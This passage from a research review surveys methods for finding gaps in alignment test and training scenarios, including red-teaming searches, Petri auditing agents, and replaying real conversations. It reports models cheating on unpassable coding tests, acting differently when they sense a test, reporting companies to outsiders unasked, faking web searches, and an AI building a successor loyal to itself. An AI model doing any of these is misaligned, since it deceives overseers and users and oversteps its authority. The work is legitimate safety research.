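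That difference is too small to conclude much from. The crowdworkers' examples worked better in three of the six comparisons, and the error counts in the paper give them an average reduction of about 18.5%, not 16.8%. The experiment does show that a language model can describe what another model's mistakes have in common about as well as a crowdworker can, for $46 instead of $1,072. It doesn't show that a model can find its own blind spots, because GPT-3.5 started from mistakes that a program had already found in a much simpler model, on tasks with known answers. A generator that never writes about shared accounts has no such mistakes to start from.

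### Coverage maps

Engineers who test self-driving cars can't list every situation on the road either, so many of them use coverage-driven verification. They choose dimensions on which situations differ, such as the weather, the type of road and what other drivers do, and give each dimension a handful of values. Each combination of values they want to test is called a bucket. A simulator then produces random scenarios, and a program records which buckets each scenario falls into and whether the car failed. The engineers generate more scenarios for empty buckets and more that resemble those in which the car failed.

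Testing every full combination soon becomes impractical, since six dimensions with five values each give 15,625 combinations. If the engineers cross only two dimensions at a time and let the others vary at random, there are 375 buckets, and each scenario falls into 15 of them. A carefully chosen set of 25 scenarios can fill every bucket, while about 145 random ones would still leave one empty on average.

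A developer could map alignment scenarios in the same way. Suppose it sorts 1,000 scenarios about honesty by the model's reason for being less than honest and by who is involved:

| Reason to be less than honest | One user | A user and the business running the service | Two users of one account |
|---|---|---|---|
| To spare someone's feelings | 410 | 90 | 12 |
| To avoid losing money | 280 | 140 | 8 |
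| To keep another person's secret | 40 | 20 | 0 |

The set has 20 scenarios in which two people use one account and 60 about another person's secret, so each heading looks covered when checked separately. No scenario has both, but this gap is visible only when the two headings are cross-tabulated.

Some gaps show up only when three or more dimensions are crossed. The party scenario combines two users, a secret, and a question from the person who mustn't know it. A set could include every pair of these features and still have no scenario with all three. Crossing three dimensions at a time would reveal the gap, but for the six dimensions above it means 2,500 buckets instead of 375.

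The more serious problem is a dimension that nobody listed. If the developer had not thought to ask who is involved, the table would have a single column with no empty cells, and coverage would look complete. OpenAI's grid of traits and domains has the same limit. Car engineers get ideas for new dimensions from accident reports, and an AI developer could get them from complaints, incident reports and court cases about broken confidences. The developer could also ask a model to suggest dimensions, but the suggestions would reflect the model's usual habits.

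Coverage-driven verification in this full form is still mostly a proposal for alignment. It is also better suited to accidental failures than to attacks. A failure rate of one in 10,000 for some bucket is useful if users end up there by chance, but it means little if an attacker can return to the same bucket every time.

### Disagreement between models

Comparing the responses of several models that learned from the same specification can reveal gaps in it. If the specification gives clear guidance for a situation, the models should respond in similar ways, so disagreement suggests that the guidance is missing or contradictory.

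*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* applied this idea on a large scale. The researchers started with 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that Claude had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had three models write, for each pair, a user request that would force an assistant to choose between the two. They then added two versions of every request in which the user leaned towards one of the values. Removing refusals and unfinished attempts left more than 410,000 scenarios.

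Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the scenarios. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and then placed every model's response on the scale. If r₁ᵛ, …, r_mᵛ are the scores of m models for value v, their disagreement on scenario x is

D(x) = max over v ∈ {v₁, v₂} of SD(r₁ᵛ, …, r_mᵛ),

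where SD is the standard deviation and v₁ and v₂ are the two values in conflict. Suppose the wife's question sets honesty against confidentiality, and six models score 5 for confidentiality while the other six score 2. The standard deviation is 1.5, which is the study's threshold for high disagreement. If all twelve models tell her that Saturday is free, D is close to zero.

More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. To see whether these scenarios exposed real problems, the researchers compared five OpenAI models' responses with OpenAI's published specification. Three judge models voted on each response, and a response failed if most of them found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

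| Scenarios (1,000 of each) | At least one OpenAI model fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When the researchers grouped scenarios by how much the five OpenAI models disagreed, all five failed in 0.7% of scenarios in the group with the least disagreement and 9.7% in the group with the most. If five models respond differently and the judges reject every response, the specification is probably at fault. In one case, a user wanted information that could be risky but also had legitimate research uses. Answering broke a safety rule, and refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions.

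The exact percentages depend heavily on the judges. Any two judges agreed only about 68% to 77% of the time, and if one judge's objection is enough to count as a failure, the failure rate rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. The finding that failures increase with disagreement is more reliable than the exact rates.

In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, Liu, Ghate and colleagues also generate conflicts between values and aim for scenarios on which models disagree. One of their scenarios resembles the couple's. A 74-year-old woman in a nursing home has terminal cancer but believes that medication will help, and her daughter asks a chatbot whether to tell her the truth. But the mother doesn't use the chatbot, so the model never has to respond to the person who doesn't know the truth.

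### When every model makes the same mistake

Looking for disagreement between models can't reveal a blind spot they all share. In one low-disagreement scenario, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges found that this refusal, though defensible, broke OpenAI's own rules, which required models to present any point on a spectrum of opinion. Scenarios in the group with the most disagreement were about 14 times as likely to make all five models fail as those in the group with the least. But if scenarios like those in the low-disagreement group are more than 14 times as common, they account for more of the shared failures.

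Models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a second dataset with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing an old panel of models with the best current ones may therefore make disagreement a weaker signal.

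*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found the same pattern among models that judge other models' replies. The errors of six leading judges had an average correlation of 0.44. Together, the six provide about as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges, by the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. The correlation between a leading judge and one with openly available weights was only 0.07. A developer looking for shared blind spots might therefore learn more by adding a weaker, differently trained model than by adding another leading one.

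*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) suggests how large the remaining gap could be, at least for questions with known answers. In the study, a panel of models answered 198 science problems. The models agreed on a wrong answer to six of them, and after a closer look the researchers counted four (2% of all the problems) as real errors. Each of the four came from a shared convention or rule of thumb, such as giving an energy per mole.

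In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4%, so flagging every question on which the models disagreed would have caught at least nine in ten of the questions the vote got wrong. This is encouraging for using disagreement to find gaps, although some of the 15 models may have been right by luck. A lucky guess is less likely when a model has to write a whole reply.

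Disagreement between models can also reveal gaps only in the scenarios they are given. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* took its values from real use but had models write the requests, which they sometimes refused to do. The paper notes that serious biological and chemical risks are underrepresented as a result.

### Searching through kinds of ordinary request

Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Automated red-teaming often produces strange, finely tuned prompts that no ordinary user would type, while a fixed list of ordinary prompts is too short to include rare failures. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead search for whole categories of request, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." If a model often misbehaves across such a category, some user will probably run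 into the problem.

The researchers collected 1.4 million requests from public sources, including WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to describe ten features of each request, such as its tone, subject and format. They then used these descriptions to train one small model to write realistic categories and another to write realistic requests within a given category. For each of 12 principles, such as "The assistant should not be sexist", they trained a reward model to score how badly a reply broke it.

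The researchers tried two ways of searching for categories of requests that the target model handles badly. In category-level reinforcement learning (CRL), the category writer proposes a category, the target model replies to requests from it, and training makes the writer more likely to propose categories that draw worse replies. The model that writes the requests stays fixed, so the requests remain natural. In query-category iteration (QCI), a program keeps the five requests that have drawn the worst replies so far, and a strong model writes a category based on what they have in common. The program then drops some of the category's features, adds random categories for variety, tries new requests and again keeps the five with the worst replies. Each search tends to settle near where it began, so the researchers ran 15 in parallel.

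With about 100,000 requests to the target model, both methods found much worse categories than random sampling did. The table gives the average score of the worst category found. A higher score means worse replies, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Target model and type of violation | Random sampling | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, support for AI supremacy | 2.9 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
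| GPT-4.1 mini, help with illegal activity | −1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, religious discrimination | −1.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

In many of the worst categories, users plainly asked for something bad, so the researchers added a filter against such requests. The results then became more surprising. When users asked Claude Opus 4.1 for short lists of business ideas in the "grey market" for cars, which is unofficial but legal, it often suggested crimes such as staging accidents to collect insurance. GPT-4.1 mini included homemade blades and lockpicks in lists of prison survival tools. When asked for an essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 described memories of a childhood in China as its own.

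Several of these failures depended on a combination of features. Llama was far more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity when the request was in Chinese and asked for a list of future technologies. A coverage map that crosses two dimensions at a time could easily miss this. Rahn and colleagues suspect that such combinations reflect the habits Murray and colleagues described, in which a model applies behaviour learned from one part of its training data to any prompt that looks similar.

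The method would probably not find the surprise party case, because the researchers kept only the first message of each conversation and this case depends on two messages. The search also requires a principle to test and a reward model that detects violations of it. Because the search looks for categories where replies are bad on average, it can miss a very common kind of request that goes wrong once in 10,000 times, even though those failures could affect more people.

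### Auditing agents

A longer test, with tools and several turns, can include both the husband's request and the wife's question. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates such tests. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, called a seed. An auditor model then plans the test, writes the system instructions, plays the users, and makes up any tool results. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores the conversation for problems such as deception and flattery, and people read the most worrying conversations.

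An audit can do a good job of testing variations on its seed scenario. Some models in Anthropic's pilot tried to report a fictional company to outsiders after finding evidence of wrongdoing in its files. The researchers then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Models reported less often if the company's leaders weren't involved or if the instructions gave the model less freedom to act. But some still tried to report companies for harmless acts such as putting sugar in sweets, which suggests that they were following the pattern of a familiar story instead of weighing the harm.

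The seeds determine which areas the audits reach. The pilot used 111 seeds on 14 models, and Anthropic wrote that this was "not enough to explore many possible edge-case behaviors". Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, bringing the total to 181. The new seeds include some about AI agents that collude and some about private information that could clear someone of blame. *Inspect Petri*, the version that Meridian Labs now maintains with a team from the UK AI Security Institute, has a similar number of seeds.

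Anthropic advises people to get ideas for seeds from real incidents, other research and talks with colleagues. It also advises them to test their drafts, sometimes on older models that misbehave more readily, and to rewrite any that mislead the auditor. This is a sensible way to collect ideas, but it doesn't measure what is missing. A model's average score also depends on how many seeds invite each kind of misbehaviour, which Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary", so a developer can't tell from a low score how often the model will misbehave in use.

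### How far audits differ from real use

An audit can test the right situation and still give the wrong result if the target model recognizes it as a test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how easily audits can be told apart from real use. As in the study of flattery tests described earlier, a judge model saw each audit paired with a real conversation and had to identify the audit. The "realism win rate" is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses wrongly, so audits indistinguishable from real use would score about 50%.

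The researchers used five seeds in which a programming task has a test that the model can't pass honestly, and the user tells the model not to change the tests. With Petri's usual method, in which the auditor invents everything, the win rate was 4.6%. When the auditor was given a library of real system instructions, tool descriptions and code, the rate rose to 32.8%. The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated about as often with both methods. This is mildly reassuring about the older audits, but the experiment had only 50 audits for each method. A model might also change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain that a situation is real.

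Real material didn't help when the situation looked like a test. In a scenario where the model learns it will soon be shut down and can prevent this, the win rate stayed near zero even with the library. Rewriting the seed in more realistic detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the library to the rewritten seed raised it only to 19.3%.

Making a test subtler can also hide the failure it was meant to reveal. For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic rewrote seeds and added a filter for implausible messages, which together led to a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. Several models also took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave, because it now came later and among more routine material. A developer who looked only at the scores could mistake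 that for better behaviour.

### Real conversations

A developer with many users can also look for gaps by studying how they use its model. To protect privacy, a model can summarize each conversation without identifying details and a program can group the summaries, so that staff see only the groups. The 3,307 values in *Stress-Testing Model Specs* came from an analysis of hundreds of thousands of Claude conversations. If the developer sorts its training scenarios into the same groups, it can compare each group's share of the training data with its share of real use, which it can't do with any of the other methods.

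This comparison is weakest for rare situations. A tool that hides very small groups to keep people from being identified also hides rare situations. And as Rahn and colleagues point out, looking for failures in a model's own traffic catches them only after they have happened.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues avoid the delay by replaying old conversations with a new model. They take a user's conversation with an earlier version of ChatGPT, remove identifying details, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Other models then look for new kinds of misbehaviour and count instances of 20 known kinds. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

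The replays looked much more like real use than traditional evaluations did. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of those in every group of traditional evaluations. Replays were also better at predicting what would change after a release. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts. When rates changed little, as with GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall as using replays.

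Replaying past conversations can reveal problems that nobody was looking for. When researchers replayed conversations from before GPT-5.1's release, their automated audit found that the model had picked up a habit of using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Their worst forecast was also for this behavior. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would do it 1.7 times in 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the replay system and the live one, which the researchers say they have since addressed.

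Williams and colleagues argue that replaying real conversations reduces the coverage problem to taking a large enough sample and detecting what goes wrong in it. Both are still hard for rare situations. If one conversation in a million resembles the couple's, a sample of 1.3 million has about a 73% chance of including one. The model that checks the replies must then identify "Saturday is free" as a lie, which it can do only if it is given the calendar or the husband's request.

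The sample also excludes people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, as well as temporary chats, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. A husband with something serious to hide seems more likely than most people to use a temporary chat.

Outside researchers rarely have access to such data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, therefore replayed WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were typically within a factor of about three of the real ones, surprisingly close for such old data. But the errors were about 37 times as large for misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks as for other kinds. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so these problems have few chances to arise.

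Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models by how often they misbehaved on WildChat conversations. For the 11 models that also had published Petri results, the two rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.97). This could mean that ordinary chats reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour in high-stakes situations. The researchers' more cautious explanation is that common faults, such as making up facts or going along with bad requests, largely determine Petri's overall scores too. In that case, a good overall Petri score is weaker evidence about rare, serious failures than its seeds would suggest. The researchers don't know which explanation is right.

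Old conversations can't show how people will use something new. If a company plans to introduce shared family accounts next month, its logs contain no conversations with couples who use one.

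## How gaps are filled

A developer can easily fill a gap it knows about. If the training data contains no conversations with couples who share an account, for example, a model can write hundreds of them on request. Gaps that nobody has identified are harder to fill. The developer can get the same model to generate more varied situations, or take situations from other sources.

### A memory of earlier batches

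A generator usually begins each batch of scenarios with no record of what it wrote in the previous one. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (Lingo and Chhajer, 2026) measured how much repetition this causes. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 200 batches of five exam questions. Of the questions in the last 50 batches, 34% were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. The share was 8% for creative-writing prompts and 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging.

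In their remedy, the model first estimates how likely another model is to suggest each idea. A program discards ideas with an estimate of 10% or more. It then compares the embedding of each remaining idea with those of all the ideas accepted so far, and rejects the idea if any similarity is above 0.85. Before each batch, the program rewrites the prompt to list recent ideas, ideas from overcrowded areas, and the number of ideas in each category. It adds one of four instructions in rotation: fill the emptiest categories, reverse an assumption that recent ideas share, borrow from another industry, or meet an extreme constraint such as costing nothing.

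The instruction to reverse assumptions is the most interesting of these for finding blind spots. In one of Lingo and Chhajer's examples, recent ideas had assumed that the customer removes the packaging, and reversing this led to a mineral shell that dissolves in water. If every recent scenario about honesty had a single user, the same instruction could lead the model to add a second user, even if no developer had thought to vary the number of users. The model would still have to identify "one user" as an assumption.

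With the full method, no late idea duplicated an early one in any of the three subjects. This is limited evidence for the full method, because the program rejects ideas using the same similarity threshold that defines a duplicate, and every version with a memory also had no such duplicates. The number of clusters among the packaging ideas is better evidence. The full method produced 17 or 18 clusters in each of three runs, while plain prompting produced 2, 14 and 17. The memory alone produced 9 in its single run. But when clusters could be as small as three ideas instead of five, plain prompting produced more clusters on average (33 against 20), so the full method's advantage depends on the minimum cluster size.

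The model's estimates of how obvious its ideas were barely correlated with how close those ideas were to the average idea. Of the four instructions, the one to fill empty categories worked worst, because the model made up the categories itself. It gave 950 ideas 707 different labels, so nearly every category looked empty. Lingo and Chhajer suggest grouping similar labels before counting them, which should help, though the groups would still contain only what the model had already written.

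Finally, they trained small classifiers to sort each dataset's ideas by category. With the number of categories held fixed, the full method raised the score for packaging from 17.1% to 19.3% but lowered the score for exam questions from 83.8% to 12.7%. The filters had left only 54 exam questions for training, compared with 355 under plain prompting. Loosening the duplicate threshold to 0.90 raised the exam-question score to 44.9%. Each classifier's test questions came from its own dataset, so the repetitive datasets may also have had easier tests. The results show that a developer can filter for variety so strictly that too little data remains, though they don't show how an assistant would behave.

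### A model that names what is missing

The earlier *Data Advisor* (Wang, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2024) tracks coverage with a written summary instead of embeddings. One model keeps a running summary of the safety issues in the dataset and identifies one that is missing or underrepresented. The generator then writes new requests about that issue. For example, if the summary lists self-harm, violence and illegal activity, the model may identify cyberbullying as missing, and the generator may write a request for help with spreading rumours about someone online.

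To test model behaviour in this study, the researchers generated 10,000 harmful requests with Data Advisor and another 10,000 with the older Self-Instruct method, then had the same model write safe replies to both sets. They trained three 7-billion-parameter base models on each set, along with ordinary instructions.

| Test | Gain in safe replies, Self-Instruct | Gain in safe replies, Data Advisor |
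|---|---|---|
| 550 harmful questions in 11 categories | 41.5 points | 51.6 points |
| 700 harmful questions in 14 categories | 26.7 points | 31.3 points |

The two sets were the same size and came from the same generator, so the difference is fairly direct evidence that better coverage improves behaviour. But this is an easy kind of gap, because the right response to nearly all of these requests is to refuse, and a model mainly has to recognize more subjects as harmful. The wife's question about Saturday is about a harmless subject and needs a different kind of answer.

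A developer can also choose more carefully from the prompts the generator has already written. *ALMA* (2024) grouped model-written prompts by similarity and then sampled from the groups. Training on 50,000 prompts chosen this way beat training on 50,000 chosen at random on every alignment benchmark tested, with the largest gains on longer prompts that need more reasoning. This kind of sampling increases the share of rare types of prompt, but it can't add types that the generator never wrote.

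### Keeping one scenario in each cell

Quality-diversity search begins with a grid like those in coverage maps and looks for the best example to put in each cell. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) used it to find prompts that draw unsafe replies, adapting an algorithm from 2015 called MAP-Elites. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which describes the same method, a user has to supply the features that define the grid, a way of rewriting a prompt, and a judge of which reply is worse. Applied to scenarios, the search works like this:

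1. Choose the features and their values, and place a few starting scenarios in the grid.
2. Pick one of the scenarios in the grid.
3. Pick a target cell, favouring cells that are empty or whose scenario causes little trouble.
4. Have a model rewrite the scenario to fit the target cell. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the original.
5. Collect the tested model's reply. If the cell is empty, the new scenario takes it. If not, a judge compares this reply with the reply to the scenario already there, and the scenario with the worse reply keeps the cell.
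6. Return to step 2.

Suppose a developer is looking for scenarios in which an assistant misleads someone. The number after each scenario below is the judge's estimate of the chance that the assistant's reply was misleading:

| Reason to be less than honest | One user | Two users of one account |
|---|---|---|
| To spare someone's feelings | A weak first novel (0.3) | Two sisters' rival wedding speeches (0.2) |
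| To keep another person's secret | A friend's surprise party (0.4) | Empty |

The program picks the friend's party and targets the empty cell. A model rewrites the scenario so that a husband plans a surprise party and his wife asks about Saturday from the same account. The assistant answers that Saturday is free, the judge scores this 0.9, and the program puts the scenario in the cell. In a later round, the program picks the wedding speeches and targets the same cell. The model rewrites that scenario so that one sister has asked the assistant not to mention her debts, and the other asks how she is doing for money. The assistant suggests asking her directly. Because that is a good reply, the program keeps the surprise party in the cell and discards the scenario about the sisters.

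Rewriting helps because a model may easily turn one scenario into another that it would almost never write from scratch. Keeping only one scenario in each cell of a grid of scenario types suits a list of failures better than a training set, where other scenarios from the same cell would also be useful practice. In each cell, *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every prompt that scores above a threshold and is worded differently enough from the others. A developer could also keep some scenarios that the assistant handles well, so that training shows it what to keep doing.

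The search fills only the cells that someone has defined. *RainbowPlus* crosses risk categories with attack styles and adapts them from a published safety taxonomy. Such a grid has no cell for a scenario like a surprise party, which is neither a risk nor an attack.

### More writers

Another way to get different scenarios is to change who writes them. The easiest way to do this is to give one model a series of personas, but in the study by Triaridis and colleagues, personas lowered the coverage of real users' behaviour for four of five models. Assigning a model topics seems to work better than assigning it personas.

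In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both lists of topics and groups of models on YouTube comments. They collected more than 2 million real comments from 2018 and 2019, too early to have been written with current chatbots. For each video, they sorted the comments into about eight "aspects", such as technical comparisons or jokes among regular viewers. Then they had models from nine companies write comments, alone or in groups of up to about 15, with and without a list of aspects.

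The human comments were still the most varied. A single model given a list of aspects matched a group of models given a list in variety of meaning, or came close, and both did better than a group without a list. The group without a list had the widest range of tone, including humour and sarcasm, but its proportions of each tone were further from those in the human comments. Adding models helped a good deal at first and then less, and models from the same company were more alike. Changing a single model's sampling settings made almost no difference.

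A good list of topics therefore helps more than a dozen extra models in covering more situations, but it is hard to get. Tripto and colleagues took their list from the human comments they were trying to match. When they had a model guess the topics for newer videos instead, the generated comments stayed about as far from the human ones. This suggests that a model can plan topics reasonably well when it has a specific video to work from, though a constitution gives it much less to go on.

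The extra variety barely affected a classifier trained to recognize emotions. It scored 0.62 or 0.63 out of 1 when trained on comments written without aspects, and 0.64 when trained on either comments written with aspects or human comments.

A base model could also write the missing examples, since post-training has not yet reduced its variety. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a base model's replies were 3.15 times as diverse as those of its aligned version, but the aligned version scored 5.95 times as high for quality. A developer could have the base model suggest situations and an assistant write them up, though the assistant might replace an unusual situation with a more familiar one.

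The evidence that these methods improve behaviour is uneven. Data Advisor and *ALMA* each improved assistants trained on the data they produced. Verbalized sampling, vocabulary dropout and Prism improved models' maths, which is a skill rather than a behaviour. For the memory of earlier batches and the groups of models, the main evidence is still a higher diversity score. Quality-diversity search produces a collection of failures, so its effect on behaviour depends on the training that follows.

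### Bringing in situations from outside

A generator that works from outside material doesn't have to think of the situation itself. Each kind of material has its own omissions:

| Source | What it supplies | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Books and articles | Situations somebody thought worth writing about | Dull everyday cases |
| Court records | Wrongdoing in detail | Harm that is legal, hidden or never prosecuted |
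| Reports on accidents and scandals | Failures that nobody planned | Near misses and harm that stayed private |
| Dilemmas on websites | Hard choices with realistic detail | Situations in which nobody notices a dilemma |
| Polls and voter guides | Disputes that divide the public | Disputes within a family or a firm |
| Experts and testers | Local knowledge and odd combinations | Whatever their instructions and experience don't suggest |
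| Simulated worlds | Situations that nobody wrote in advance | Anything the simulated people would never do |

The simplest method puts a document in the generator's prompt. *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text* (2024) gives a model a passage and a named value, and asks for varied questions about situations that test the value. Tice and colleagues generated the questions in *Alignment Pretraining* similarly, by giving blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters on AI safety to Claude Opus 4.5. One passage, from the scenario *AI 2027*, describes an AI that designs its successor to be loyal to the AI itself. Claude turned this into a question about whether an AI would build its successor to follow the developers' goals or the AI's own.

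A large set of training documents can still cover few situations. The researchers had six models write nearly 15 million documents, but these elaborated on only 2,671 questions, with more than 5,000 documents per question. The documents took many forms, from news articles to film plots, but another million on the same questions would have added few new situations.

Court records are a source of real crimes. Kefan Song and Yanjun Qi's *ANCHOR*, a different study from the self-play one of the same name mentioned earlier, draws on CourtListener, an archive of more than 10 million court records. A program finds crimes in US federal cases and rewrites them as neutral instructions, without words like "fraud", because real criminals don't describe their tasks that way. Several judge models then check that the instructions keep the harmful purpose. In one example, somebody falsifies a fund's records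 to hide trading losses and diverts $133,000 meant for a start-up. A model asked for examples of fraud might well produce something vaguer.

When court records supply the examples of deceit, the choice of court determines which kinds the data includes. Federal prosecutors don't pursue harmless deceit such as surprise parties, and they probably wouldn't take much interest in a husband who emptied a joint savings account, though a divorce court might. Court records also cover only cases where somebody discovered the harm and complained, so they would not include an assistant whose lies were never detected.

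Ethics websites offer situations that may never have reached a court. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) collected 345 long dilemmas written by people. In one, a bank teller has mistakenly paid a customer $900 too much and will lose her job if her manager reports the loss. The dilemma is whether to take the money back out of the customer's account. Two annotators who grew up outside the United States judged 21% of the dilemmas to be specific to that country, though their agreement was only moderate.

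Simplifying the stories significantly changed models' accuracy. Models were also bad at recognizing when a dilemma had no clear answer. If a character cared equally about both sides, the correct answer was that the action's acceptability was ambiguous, but GPT-5 gave this answer 24% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 gave it 51% of the time. When the character leaned to one side, both were right about 95% of the time. Collecting good dilemmas is therefore not enough, because a model that sees a clear answer where there isn't one may write or approve the wrong replies.

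Lists of political disputes often exist already. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) took 97 proposals in eight policy areas, including a tax on aviation, from Swedish voter guides, which are online questionnaires that match people with parties. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) took 20 American issues, such as gun control and birthright citizenship, from opinion polls. With such lists, a developer doesn't have to rely on a model's idea of what is controversial. But each list covers one country at one time, and pollsters tend to ask about disputes that are already public.

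*ANCHOR*, *CLASH* and the two political studies use their material to test models. They don't show whether training on it would make a model behave better.

### Experts and simulated worlds

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a project of Thomson Reuters with partners including Imperial College London, trained open models from the Chinese company Alibaba on situations that people supplied, to make their values fit a document called the Public AI Constitution. Experts questioned an early version of the model on a wide range of subjects, including political and historical ones on which credible accounts differ or governments have an official position. When a reply didn't fit the constitution, the experts corrected or rewrote it, and the model was then trained to prefer the new reply to its own. Other models produced more pairs of replies by rewriting replies with the constitution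 in their prompts.

The realigned models gained roughly 75 points out of 100 on a test of geopolitically contested topics, while their general ability stayed within a point of where it started. The experts' questions were not the only cause of the gain. The researchers had edited the models' weights directly before this training to suppress the unwanted behaviour, and the pairs written by other models also contributed.

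Across the wider project, Chen and colleagues directed their experts towards subjects that the existing training data covered thinly. This is a sensible division of labour because a program can find a sparse region among millions of embeddings, which no person could do. An expert can then say what belongs there, and can usually judge whether the subject has been neglected or hardly exists, which the program can't determine.

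Human testers can also draw on their own lives. Someone who shares an account with a spouse might think of the party within minutes, while a team of young engineers who all have their own accounts might never think of it. Testers are also limited by their instructions. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers were trying to bait a model into saying something objectionable, so they had little reason to ask a polite question about Saturday.

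A simulated world can produce situations that nobody thought of in advance. A developer could create a household of simulated people who share an assistant, give each of them a calendar, a bank account and some private plans, and simulate a few months. If a birthday comes up, one of them may secretly plan a party, and another may ask the assistant about Saturday. Researchers have already built simulated social networks, and on a platform called Moltbook, AI agents talk to one another without human participants. Tripto and colleagues point out that little research has examined whether such agents behave as variedly as people do.

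There is good reason to doubt that simulated users can fill these gaps. Mehri and colleagues found that simulated users were too polite and too similar to one another, so members of a simulated household might never keep secrets. The developer also decides what the simulated world contains. If every simulated person has a separate account, the simulation will never produce the problem of a couple sharing one, however long it runs.

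Situations from the same world also resemble one another. *OfficeTown* (2026), which tests agents on office tasks, warns that tasks from the same organization or project may not be independent. Suppose 1,000 scenarios come from ten simulated firms, 100 from each, and results within each firm have a correlation of 0.1. They would give about as much information about the average failure rate as 1,000/(1 + 99 × 0.1), or 92, independent scenarios. Adding 1,000 scenarios from ten new firms would therefore provide far more information than adding 1,000 from the same ten.

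### Situations with no precedent

Court cases, articles, polls and collected dilemmas all describe the past, but they can still help cover new situations, which often raise the same problems as older ones. Few people have shared an AI assistant with a spouse for long, for example, but family doctors have always treated both partners in a marriage and have had to keep one's confidence without lying to the other. A person or model could turn a case from medical ethics into a good scenario about a couple who share an assistant by putting the assistant in the doctor's place.

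Other situations have no such parallel. Suppose the husband talks to one copy of the assistant and the wife to another, and the two copies later combine their notes to plan the family's week. Doctors also keep secrets, but a doctor who knows one can't be merged with a doctor who doesn't. Documents can help only if someone has already speculated about the problem, perhaps in a story or a paper on AI safety. Experts and simulations are more likely to help, because they can start from how the product works instead of from what has happened. For example, a developer that plans to let copies share notes could add that feature to a simulated household before releasing it.

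### Repairing a gap once someone finds it

If a tester finds that the assistant tells the wife Saturday is free, the developer could train on that conversation alone, but the model might learn little beyond how to answer questions about Saturday. A better repair starts with finding out which other situations cause the same failure.

To find how far a gap extends, the developer changes one feature of the scenario at a time. The assistant may also lie when the users are flatmates and when the secret is a present, but not when the secret involves money or when the wife asks outright whether her husband is hiding something. That pattern would suggest that the model lies when both the secret and the question seem harmless, perhaps because it doesn't detect that the two people want different things. The training scenarios should then cover all such cases, with different relationships, secrets,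 tools and ways of asking.

Examples written to fill a gap should also include cases just outside it. If the gap concerns keeping a husband's secret from his wife, some examples should show her asking when her own dentist appointment is and the assistant telling her. An assistant trained only on secrets might start referring users to their husbands for ordinary questions too, much as Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims about inventors along with false ones.

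Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Forewarned is Forearmed*, automated much of this loop. They trained a proposer model to write requests like those in a starting set. The proposer wrote a large batch, and a program removed near-duplicates and invalid requests. The target model answered the rest, and a check sorted the requests by whether the target had failed. They then trained the proposer to prefer requests that caused failures, and repeated the process. Finally, they trained the target on the requests it had failed on, paired with better answers.

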